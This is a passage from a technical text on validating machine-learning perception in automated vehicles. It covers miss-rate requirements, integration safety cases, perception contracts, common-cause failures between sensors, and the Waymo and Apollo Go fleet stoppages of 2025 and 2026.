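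All these calculations also assume that conditions in use match those in the test. Cima and colleagues state this as the assumption that the team has identified the operating conditions correctly and that both the test data and the images in use are independent samples from them. Statistical checks on brightness or contrast can reveal a mismatch but cannot rule one out. Brightening a dark image does not make up for the mismatch either, because the original may contain less information.

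Dalla Corte makes the same assumption in a method for networks that output a number instead of a label. The method limits how often the error may exceed a safety threshold, both over the whole test set and within groups of cases. For minor failures, the overall limit is 10% minus an allowance for the difference between test and use. Dalla Corte chose the 10% as an ambitious value that a well-trained model can reach, and relies on other safeguards for the rest. Although the figure resembles Pai's 0.1, it does not follow from an accident target.

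Pai recognises that the miss rate can drift, and suggests considering how long the mix of images is likely to remain stable. A requirement of 0.1 misses per image should therefore state how long it applies, as well as under what conditions. It might apply for one year at named airports, and end earlier if one of them replaces painted signs with illuminated ones.

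## Validating a perception component in the system that uses it

A supplier can test a network against the runway-sign requirement without the aircraft. But a network that passes can still make the aircraft unsafe, because of clustered misses or for other reasons.

### Why a detector's own tests are not enough

For ordinary software, an assessor traces each requirement to the code that implements it and checks that the tests run all of that code. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain why neither check works for a trained network. The training data define most of the network's task implicitly, and nobody can trace "recognise people on the track" to particular parameter values. Code coverage also means little, because a single random image can run most of the code.

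They suggest dividing the operating conditions into very small pieces and testing each one. For the shuttle, one piece might be "adult crossing from the left, at dusk, on a wet road". This gives the assessor something definite to check, although people still have to think of the pieces. Thomas and Conrad expect such measures to bring a learned component to about the level of ordinary quality management, perhaps slightly above it. Most safety-critical uses require more than that, and the system around the component has to provide it.

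A single score can also hide very different errors. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds. Suppose two detectors each look for 1,000 people, half of them within 15 m and half between 15 and 40 m away:

| Detector | Missed within 15 m | Missed from 15 to 40 m | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 95% |
| Y | 50 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 95% |

The shuttle needs 12 m to stop from 8 m/s, so X's misses do no harm, while Y misses one in ten of the people the shuttle is about to reach. But X can be unsafe in a faster vehicle. At 15 m/s, a vehicle with the same brakes and half-second delay needs about 36 m to stop. If X first reports a person at 15 m, that vehicle hits them at √(15² − 2 × 4 × 7.5) ≈ 12.8 m/s. Supplier A therefore needs to know how fast the customer drives before it can judge from recall whether its detector is good enough.

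In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in position, size and speed, predicted driving performance better than the widely used average precision. The researchers advise against relying only on scores based on how a planner reacts to the detections, even though such scores seem designed to predict driving performance.

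The shuttle's own movement also changes what the camera sees. Suppose hard braking dips the nose by one degree. As with a badly mounted camera, someone at 15 m then appears to be at 17.3 m. The planner may then ease the brakes. The nose rises, the person appears closer again, and the planner brakes harder. Supplier A cannot find this oscillation in recorded images, because a recording stays the same whatever the planner does.

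A detector's errors cause harm only through their effect on the planner. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated collision involving Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned its path accordingly. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. When it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid the collision. With the same detector, a planner that remembered the pedestrian for another second might have avoided it.

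Many errors have no such effect. *MoDitector* (2025) reports a test that added random noise to the outputs of the perception, prediction and planning modules. The noise was not effective at causing system failures unless it was extreme. Random errors may partly cancel out from one frame to the next, whereas Apollo's short gap came just as the software was choosing a new path. An integrator who injects only random noise could therefore wrongly conclude that the planner tolerates errors in general.

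### Component scores compared with driving

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares a perception model's results with those of the driving system that uses it. The researchers disturbed camera images and lidar data at increasing intensities, then measured both the change in the model's output and how the system drove.

With lidar, most failures were collisions, and some followed small changes in the detector's output. One disturbance affected the detector only modestly, yet at intensity 1 the system failed after completing 10% of the run. Another caused a failure while the detector's output stayed close to normal. Disturbances that strongly degraded the detector did not always lead to a failure.

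The camera results were also hard to predict from the model's errors. One disturbance affected the model most at intensity 4, but the system failed only at intensity 5. Another caused the largest average deviation from the intended path even though the model's error was low. Supplier A's robustness tests can therefore show which disturbances change the detector's output, but the integrator cannot use them to rank the disturbances by danger.

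### A safety assessment of Apollo

*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assesses the perception system of Apollo 7.0 for a 3.4 km stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. The assessors described the road, analysed the hazards and set safety goals for the vehicle. They used fault trees to derive goals for each component, and from these wrote requirements for the ordinary software and the machine-learning parts. For each requirement, they looked for a design decision in Apollo that fulfilled it.

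They arrived at 58 requirements and found 38 of them fulfilled in the design. Most of the requirements specific to machine learning were not.

A requirement counts as fulfilled here if the design contains a suitable measure, which doesn't guarantee that the measure works on the road. Nor can we infer a crash rate from the 20 unfulfilled requirements. An integrator might also meet some of them outside the perception system, for instance with a lower speed limit. The assessors could still use established methods at every step, including setting requirements for the learned parts, but they had no design that met those requirements.

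### From a limit on crashes to a test of single frames

Validation must also connect the two levels, so that a test result for the detector supports a claim about crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a template for this part of the safety argument in *The missing link*, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Vaicenavicius and colleagues had already made the connection for one simplified car that stops for stationary objects. ISCaP is meant for any scenario the integrator can define, and it accounts for conditions such as rain that make misperceptions more likely.

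The central idea is the "hazardous misperception pattern", which has two parts:

- a scenario in which a particular action by the vehicle would lead to a crash, given how the other road users react;
- all the sequences of misperceptions that would make the vehicle take that action.

In one example, a car is waiting to turn left at an intersection. The dangerous action is to start turning when an oncoming car is too close to stop. The pattern includes every sequence of frames in which the detector misses or misplaces the oncoming car badly enough to cause that turn. (A frame is one sensor reading and the detector's output for it.) Missing a car on the road behind is also a misperception, but it isn't part of this pattern.

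The integrator lists the patterns and gives each a share of the permitted crash rate:

P(crash caused by a misperception) ≤ R + Σ (C × M × E), summed over all patterns.

- E is how often the scenario occurs. This figure comes from the hazard analysis of the vehicle.
- M is the probability that the detector produces one of the harmful sequences during the scenario.
- C is the probability of a crash once such a sequence has occurred. Engineers can estimate it by injecting the misperceptions in simulation, or set it to 1 to be safe.
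- R covers crashes that fit none of the patterns.

M is the only term that normally changes with the detector, and it is hard to measure directly because a harmful sequence is rare. Engineers therefore divide it by condition:

M = Σ (probability of a harmful sequence in the condition × share of the condition), summed over all conditions.

The shares can come from other sources, such as weather records or vehicle sales figures. For each condition, a "linking expression" then connects the probability of the sequence to the single-frame miss rate, which supplier A can test. That test counts only misses that belong to the pattern. When supplier A retrains the detector, it repeats the frame tests, and the rest of the argument can stay as it is.

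### The stopped-car example

Salay and colleagues analyzed one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. They used PointPillars, a detector for lidar data, and the KITTI recordings, which were made in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight.

The car drives at 11.11 m/s (40 km/h) and starts braking gently about 35 m before the stopped vehicle. In the worst case, the system loses track of that vehicle when the car is 19.65 m away and has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If the car then accelerates for 0.48 s, even emergency braking cannot prevent a crash. At ten frames a second, 0.48 s rounds up to five frames. The tracker drops a vehicle only after nine misses, so the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times to make a crash unavoidable. The longest approach lasts 55 frames.

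The linking expression is the binomial formula again, this time for 14 or more misses in 55 frames. Salay and colleagues tested ordinary and crowded scenes separately, because they expected more misses in crowds:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, allowing for sample size | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
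| Largest likely share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to M | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one harmful sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues set C to 1 and assumed one approach every 500 m. The car covers 1.11 m per frame, so E is 1.11/500 ≈ 0.0022, and the limit for this pattern is

1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

This is a probability per frame, and the car processes 36,000 frames an hour. Even a probability this low allows one crash in roughly 5,000 km from a single pattern.

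The figure is an upper limit, so the car could crash less often. Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped vehicle at every intersection and a crash after any 14 misses, even though the tracker can bridge some sequences with gaps. Nearly 90% of the limit comes from crowded scenes, where the detector's measured miss rate was lower, because the sample had only 67 crowded frames. If 1,479 crowded frames had given the same 4.5% miss rate, the limit would fall to about a ninth of its value with no change to the detector.

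Other assumptions make the figure too low. The 4.5% miss rate comes from three misses in 67 frames, too few for the normal approximation that Salay and colleagues used to calculate the upper limit. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 15% instead of 11%, which raises M to about one in 640 approaches.

The formula also treats the frames as independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars, but acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, those misses would add 10⁻³ to M, ten times the published total. Salay and colleagues propose a separate linking expression for unusual cars.

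They also assumed that every other component works as designed, considered only missed vehicles, and did not specify R. For R, they suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. However, that list is based on human drivers, who rarely forget a car they saw a second ago, so it may omit scenarios in which a perception component does.

The method is still useful because it shows how much the requirement on the detector depends on the rest of the car. If the planning team shortens the tracker's memory from nine frames to four, nine misses are enough for a crash. At the same 6.7% miss rate, the probability of a harmful sequence in ordinary scenes then rises from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 0.01, roughly 900 times as high, although the detector's test results stay the same.

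### Perception contracts

A perception contract replaces the rates with a set of permitted outputs. The integrator proves that the vehicle stays safe for every output in the set, and supplier A shows that the detector never produces an output outside the set.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it for a system that has to stay within R, a set of safe states from which a suitable command always keeps the vehicle in R. (This R has nothing to do with the remainder in ISCaP.) For each true state x, the contract M(x) is a set of outputs that satisfies two conditions:

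- Conformance: in every state x in R, and in every environment the contract covers, the perception component's output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: in every state x in R, the controller's response to any output in M(x) keeps the vehicle in R.

If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R is still in R after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. The work can be split because the integrator can prove correctness without the detector, and supplier A can test conformance without the planner.

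For the shuttle, suppose that the planner brakes fully as soon as the detector reports a person at 14 m or less, and keeps braking. The shuttle needs 12 m to stop, measured from the image that triggers the braking, and it moves 0.8 m between images. Let e be the largest amount by which the detector may overestimate the distance. In the worst case, the person is just over 14 − e away in one image, and the report is still slightly above 14 m. At the next image they are 0.8 m closer, so the shuttle stops in time if

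14 − e − 0.8 ≥ 12, or e ≤ 1.2 m.

M(x) can therefore contain every reported distance up to x + 1.2 m. Reports that are too short only make the shuttle brake early. If the detector could overestimate the distance by 1.5 m, braking might start at 11.7 m, which is too late. "Nobody there" is not in the set, so a single missed person within braking distance violates this contract. Since every real detector sometimes misses people, the integrator would need a planner that tolerates short gaps in detection and a contract that covers them.

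Researchers have built such contracts from data to verify lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight before operation. During operation, the vehicle cannot look up M(x) because it doesn't know the true state x. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract by estimating, for each output, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in that set. If the shuttle's detector reports 14 m and the person could be as close as 12.8 m, the planner would use 12.8 m.

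They learned this reverse relation from about 5,000 pairs of true states and observations, collected in three hours of simulated driving. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose parameters are probability distributions, so repeated queries give a range of outputs.

Then they tested the method in CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real perception models, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the added safety did not come from driving very slowly.

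Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to violations of conformance, in which the estimated set did not contain the true state. On test data not used in training, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. The proof requires 100%, so the safety guarantee does not apply to the system they tested. They acknowledge that any contract learned from data has this problem.

Their results by controller show another limit:

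| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The perception models, roads and weather were the same in each row. The controllers probably either brought the car into positions where the accuracy of the learned sets differed, or left different margins for error. A conformance figure measured with one controller may therefore not hold for another, so the work may not divide neatly between supplier and integrator.

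The proof also assumes that a command safe in the most dangerous state is safe in every less dangerous one. This is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a near obstacle also stops for a distant one, but less plausible for steering. If the car might be 1 m left of the lane's centre or 0.9 m right of it, steering firmly to the right helps in the first case but moves the car further from the centre in the second.

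The shuttle's integrator can combine both methods, using a contract to cover ordinary distance errors, where a proof is possible, and an ISCaP argument to bound how often the detector stays outside the permitted set long enough to cause a crash.

### End-to-end models

Both methods need an output that engineers can compare with the real scene. An end-to-end model is one network trained to turn sensor data directly into a planned path or a steering command. It doesn't have to produce a list of pedestrians that one team guarantees and another relies on. Without one, the integrator has nothing inside the model to write a contract for and loses most of the savings from testing in parts.

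Some developers make their models produce intermediate results. The research model UniAD, for example, outputs tracked objects, a map and predicted movements before it produces a plan. Engineers can score these results and use them to investigate a bad plan. However, they are a weak basis for a contract, because UniAD's planning stage uses internal features of the network and not only the object list an engineer sees, so a pedestrian can appear in the list and still have no influence on the path.

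Developers also score the planned path itself, most simply by measuring its distance from the recorded path of a human driver. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares such scores with results from a simulator in which the model controls the car. UniAD had the lowest path error among the models trained without copying another model, but the second-worst driving score. Across all the models, the rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

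A newer score, PDMS, did much better. It follows the planned path for a few seconds through recorded traffic and checks for collisions, progress and comfort. Among eight models, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90, although the model ranked third by PDMS ranked fifth by driving score. Developers can use PDMS to discard weak models before the resource-intensive closed-loop tests, but the remaining models still have to pass them.

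The evidence on complete systems also comes mostly from modular designs. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) includes 37 studies of complete driving systems, of which 29 cover modular systems and 8 cover end-to-end models.

Another approach is to apply the contract to the whole model. The integrator specifies requirements for every planned path, such as staying on the road and keeping at least 1 m away from any object the radar detects. Separate conventional software then checks each path before the vehicle follows it. Thomas and Conrad include such pairs of a learned component and a conventional checker among their measures for trains. The checker needs its own perception, but this can be simpler because it only has to detect whether the path is clear.

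Part of ISCaP also carries over. The integrator can still define the stopped-car scenario, estimate how often it occurs, and work out that 0.48 s of acceleration at the wrong moment leads to a crash. But the test team has to run the whole model in a closed loop and count how often the car stops braking, instead of counting missed frames in recordings.

### Which claims a supplier can test alone

The integrator can sort the claims about the shuttle's detector by what testing each one requires. Supplier A can independently test timing, message format and hardware, as long as it uses the shuttle's computer under a realistic load.

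It can also test error patterns by condition, but only for a fixed version of everything around the detector. The contract should therefore specify the tracker, the planner, the top speed, the camera mounting and the routes. If the integrator changes one of them, as with the tracker's memory, supplier A's measurements may remain valid while the limit they have to meet changes. Testing claims about the shuttle's behavior requires running the detector, planner and vehicle together, first in simulation and then on a test track.

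| Test | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | Each report leaves the detector within 0.2 s of the image | A clock can measure this on the shuttle's computer |
| Detector alone | Distances are in metres, and each time stamp gives the moment of exposure | The message format defines both |
| Detector alone | The camera withstands the specified vibration and temperatures | A laboratory can reproduce these conditions |
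| Detector alone, everything else frozen | At dusk, the miss rate for people within 15 m stays below the limit | The 15 m depends on speed and brakes, and the mix of scenes depends on the route |
| Detector alone, everything else frozen | In low sun, harmful runs of missed images stay below the limit | The tracker and planner determine how long a harmful run is |
| Detector alone, everything else frozen | The detector never overestimates a distance by more than 1.2 m | The 1.2 m depends on when the planner brakes, and the camera's tilt affects the error |
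| Detector, planner and vehicle together | The shuttle stops before it reaches a person in its path | Every module contributes to the result |
| Detector, planner and vehicle together | The brakes do not alternate when the nose dips | The braking changes the next image |
| Detector, planner and vehicle together | The planner still allows for a person whom the detector loses for a few images | The harm depends on when the planner chooses a new path |

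## Finding the failures that modules share

In the fault tree, the integrator multiplied 10⁻³ by 10⁻³ to get a joint miss probability of 10⁻⁶ for the camera and the radar. Suppose instead that 5% of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain in the dark, that makes the other sensor miss the same pedestrian. The joint probability rises to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. The total for the tree rises from 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one encounter in about 19,000, although each sensor's own miss rate is unchanged.

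### The beta factor

This calculation uses the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s for redundant safety equipment. Beta (β) is the share of a module's failures that come from a shared cause and affect all the redundant modules at once. If each sensor misses a pedestrian with probability p, then

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

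The βp term covers the shared misses, and the squared term covers the coincidences. Even a small β makes the shared misses more important:

| β | Both sensors miss | Total for the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

At 5%, the pair is still about 20 times less likely to fail than either sensor alone, so the radar is worth having. Adding a lidar helps little if the same shared cause affects it too. The sensor branch's failure probability would stay at about 5 × 10⁻⁵, whereas it would have been 10⁻⁹ if all three sensors failed independently. The integrator gains more by removing the shared cause than by buying the lidar.

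The model was made for identical parts with equal failure rates, but a camera and a radar differ in both design and failure rate. If the radar misses ten times as many people as the camera, the misses they share are a ten times larger fraction of the camera's misses than of the radar's. It is then clearer to use the share of the camera's missed pedestrians that the radar also misses. That share is about 5.1% in the example with equal sensors. Like the miss rate itself, it depends on the weather and the route.

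### Why separate tests are tempting

If a sensor finds every pedestrian in n independent encounters, the team can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that each sensor's miss rate is below 10⁻³ therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Showing directly that the pair's joint miss rate is below 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million encounters in which at least one sensor finds the pedestrian. If the shuttle meets 200 pedestrians in its path each day, the separate tests take 15 days and the joint test takes 41 years.

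The short tests cannot show that the sensors fail independently, which multiplying their results assumes. Even if the sensors share 5% of their misses, there is an 86% chance that 3,000 encounters will include no joint miss.

The team could instead look only at pedestrians the camera misses and count how many the radar finds. If it finds 59 out of 59, the radar shares at most 5% of the camera's misses, again with 95% confidence. On the road this takes as long as testing the pair for 5 × 10⁻⁵, because the camera needs about 59,000 encounters to produce 59 misses. It is faster only if the team can provoke camera misses on a test track or collect them from existing recordings. The result then applies only to the conditions the team chose, which will not include a shared cause that nobody thought of.

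### Searching for shared causes

So the integrator has to search the design for shared causes as well as test for them. The search starts from the fault tree:

1. Take every cut set with two or more events. Include pairs in which one module or person is supposed to make up for another's failure.
2. For each pair, go through the checklist below and ask both suppliers what they use, by name and version.
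3. Follow each answer back beyond the direct supplier. Two labelling firms may pass their work to the same subcontractor.
4. Remove the shared item, or enter its failure in the tree as a separate event that can cause both misses.

| Shared item | How it could affect the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Power | One fuse feeds the camera and the radar |
| Clock | Both sensors take the time from one clock, which jumps, and the planner discards all their reports as old |
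| Network | Both send their reports through one switch, which freezes |
| Weather | Heavy rain at night shortens the range of both |
| Training data | Supplier B trained the radar's software on labels generated from camera images, so people the camera missed count as empty road |
| Labelling firm | One firm labels data for both suppliers and tells its staff to skip people sitting on the ground |
| Base model | Both suppliers adapted the same pretrained network, with the same blind spots |
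| Map | The software for both sensors ignores objects outside the mapped road, and the map lacks a new crossing |
| Staff | One technician aligns both sensors against the same wrong reference mark |

An electrical diagram will show the shared fuse but not the labels or the base model, which suppliers may regard as trade secrets. The integrator needs a clause in each contract that requires the supplier to disclose them, at least to an independent assessor who can compare the two suppliers' disclosures.

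Possenti and colleagues add two kinds of fault that the checklist can miss. Software can freeze or delay sensor data before the vehicle combines the sources, which spoils the combined data even if the sensors work. An external disturbance can also act together with an internal problem, such as wear or a shifted mount. The result may look like ordinary clutter in the scene, so a check built to find single faults may miss it.

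Recorded errors can point to a cause missing from the list. Werling and colleagues predict each error from known influences and then examine the remaining error. In their example, the remaining errors in a camera's position and speed estimates are correlated, because the camera calculates speed from successive positions. The integrator can do the same with distance errors from the camera and the radar. If these are still correlated after the integrator has accounted for range, rain and light, something else links them. This works only for people that both sensors report, so it finds shared inaccuracy more easily than cases where both sensors miss a person.

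### Splitting a safety requirement between two parts

Independence also affects how rigorously suppliers must develop their modules. ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which two independent parts share a safety requirement and the suppliers can develop them to lower levels than a single part would need. An ASIL D requirement can become one at C and one at A, two at B, or one at D and one at QM. Engineers write the original level in brackets, as in B(D), so that nobody mistakes the part for an ordinary B component.

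Each part must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. Suppose "report every pedestrian in the path" is an ASIL D requirement and the integrator assigns B(D) to both the camera and the radar. This split could work by day. At night, supplier A's contract guarantees nothing for the camera, so only the radar meets the requirement and the split is invalid. The split is also invalid if the planner waits for both sensors to report a pedestrian before it brakes, because neither sensor can protect the pedestrian alone.

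The integrator must also show that the parts are independent. One part's failure must not cause the other's, as would happen if a short circuit in the radar cut the camera's power, and no single cause may make both fail in a way that violates the requirement. The evidence ZVEI wants for QM software on a shared computer is not enough here, because it covers only failures that spread from one piece of software to another. Splitting the requirement also does not change the limits on random hardware failures, and the integrator must still test the combined parts at the original level.

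A successful split does not give a numerical miss rate. It also does not cover functional insufficiencies, such as two fault-free detectors missing the same wheelchair user, so the integrator still needs the ISO 21448 analysis.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, try to apply decomposition within a single neural network. They propose a separate branch for each type of sensor and liken the branches to independent redundant parts. The network merges the branches' outputs into one shared internal representation. If the camera fails, the remaining branches should still supply enough information for the system to continue.

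Their implementation weakens the comparison. It projects the lidar's measurements onto the camera image, aligns them with the camera feed, and passes the combined data to one vision network. A wrong calibration could misplace the lidar's measurements, and an error in the shared network could affect the results from both sensors. Kirchner and colleagues describe the concept without testing it and leave how to verify independence to future work.

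### Separate teams can fail on the same inputs

One way to try to make parts independent is to give the same job to separate teams. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this for ordinary software in a 1986 experiment. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

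Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99% of them. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and as many as eight versions failed on the same input.

Some parts of the problem were evidently harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places. The experiment used students and one small task, so its factor of ten does not transfer to other software. But it refutes the idea that separate development alone justifies multiplying failure rates.

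Hard inputs can connect two sensors in the same way, even if they share no part at all. Suppose that 1% of the shuttle's encounters happen in heavy rain at night, when each sensor independently misses 5% of pedestrians. In all other encounters, each misses about 0.05%. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still 10⁻³:

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 ≈ 10⁻³.

The probability that both miss the same person is

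0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵,

about 25 times the product of the overall rates. The integrator can avoid this particular error by multiplying within each condition and then adding the results, as long as it knows which conditions matter.

### Measuring shared errors in learned models

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) measured how often the errors of different models coincide and found correlated errors, particularly where models shared similar algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. That supports including those items in the checklist. But the paper calls itself a starting point and limits its conclusions to the datasets and models it used. It also derives no upper bound on the correlation, so an integrator cannot take a β for a camera and a radar from it.

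*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer to the shuttle's problem by comparing a camera detector with a lidar detector, one object at a time. It looks for object properties that explain why one detector finds an object and the other doesn't, whereas earlier studies mostly examined how performance changes with outside conditions such as weather or distance. The results could help a vehicle decide which sensor to trust for a given object.

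For a safety argument, however, the integrator also has to count the objects that neither detector finds. With the shuttle's numbers, one million encounters would give these average counts:

| Result | Independent sensors | 5% shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the camera misses | 999 | 949 |
| Only the radar misses | 999 | 949 |
| Both miss | 1 | 51 |

Disagreements fall by only 5%, while joint misses rise by a factor of 51. A team that monitors only disagreements would hardly notice the change, and might even take the small fall as good news. The joint misses don't appear in the shuttle's own records, which show an empty road, so someone has to find the missed people with a separate sensor or by watching the recordings.

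### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Vehicles in a fleet have even more in common than the sensors in one vehicle do. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes.

Data that Waymo gave to the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo says just over 800 cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars. Its summary of a city hearing says that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least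 63 cases and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

Waymo's explanation, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, is that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a sudden rise in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers.

It is less clear whether the mobile network contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts suspected a loss of mobile service. A Waymo spokesperson partly confirmed this in an email quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, attributing some of the delay to the outage's effect on "local connectivity". Waymo's later account mentions only the number of requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated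 driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have.

The shared dependency in Waymo's account is its remote assistants, who respond when cars request help. Waymo has about 70 of them, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. They can cover many cars if the requests come at different times, but the blackout made the cars need help at the same time and may also have slowed the connection to the assistants.

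Company D could have the same problem on a small scale. Suppose one person answers requests from ten shuttles and takes a minute on each. If each shuttle asks once an hour, that person is busy for ten minutes an hour. In a blackout, each shuttle asks again after every two minutes of driving. The person can still answer only one request a minute, so each shuttle gets an answer about once every ten minutes. It drives for two minutes and then waits in the road for about eight, whereas a test with one shuttle would show a wait of one minute.

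The harm also grows with the number of stopped vehicles. An ambulance can drive around one shuttle waiting near the hospital, but four could block the road. The integrator should therefore add a column to the FMEA for the effect of every vehicle failing in the same way at once.

Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., 14 minutes after the mayor texted its chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

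The city has no power to regulate robotaxis, so the state handled most of the official response. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that California's Public Utilities Commission and Department of Motor Vehicles both said they were looking into the incident, and that the department was already drafting rules for remote drivers. The commission also asked robotaxi companies and others how the stoppages had affected police and fire services, according to the city's transport agency, SFMTA (2026). Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for this. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo still would not give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say how long its cars had blocked traffic. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check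 how far the staffing fell short.

Waymo apologised at the hearing and said it had changed the driving system, trained more of its hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency. It is also giving its cars information about regional power outages, so that they hesitate less at dark intersections. Giving cars this information reduces their dependence on remote staff more directly than hiring would. But the information is a shared input, and Waymo needs to know what its cars would do if it were wrong.

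### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. The city's traffic police began receiving reports at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries.

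The number of cars is less certain. The figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at about 80 to 100 and says several other vehicles ran into stopped cars.

The cause is even less certain. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), a passenger says an automated message in his car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网科技 states as fact that the cars lost their connection and that this triggered their rule to stop where they were, but it names no source.

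No cause has been published, but the numbers show that the failures were connected. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 failed independently once in 1,000 hours and stood still for half an hour, an average of 0.5 cars would be stopped at any moment, and 100 at once would be practically impossible. The shared dependency is probably the central system or the connection to it. A faulty software update or an expired security certificate could produce the same pattern, but would need a different remedy.

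China responded nationally by suspending new licences for driverless vehicles, according to a late-April Bloomberg report citing unnamed sources, published in The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or expand to new cities. Three agencies had met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own operations. Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

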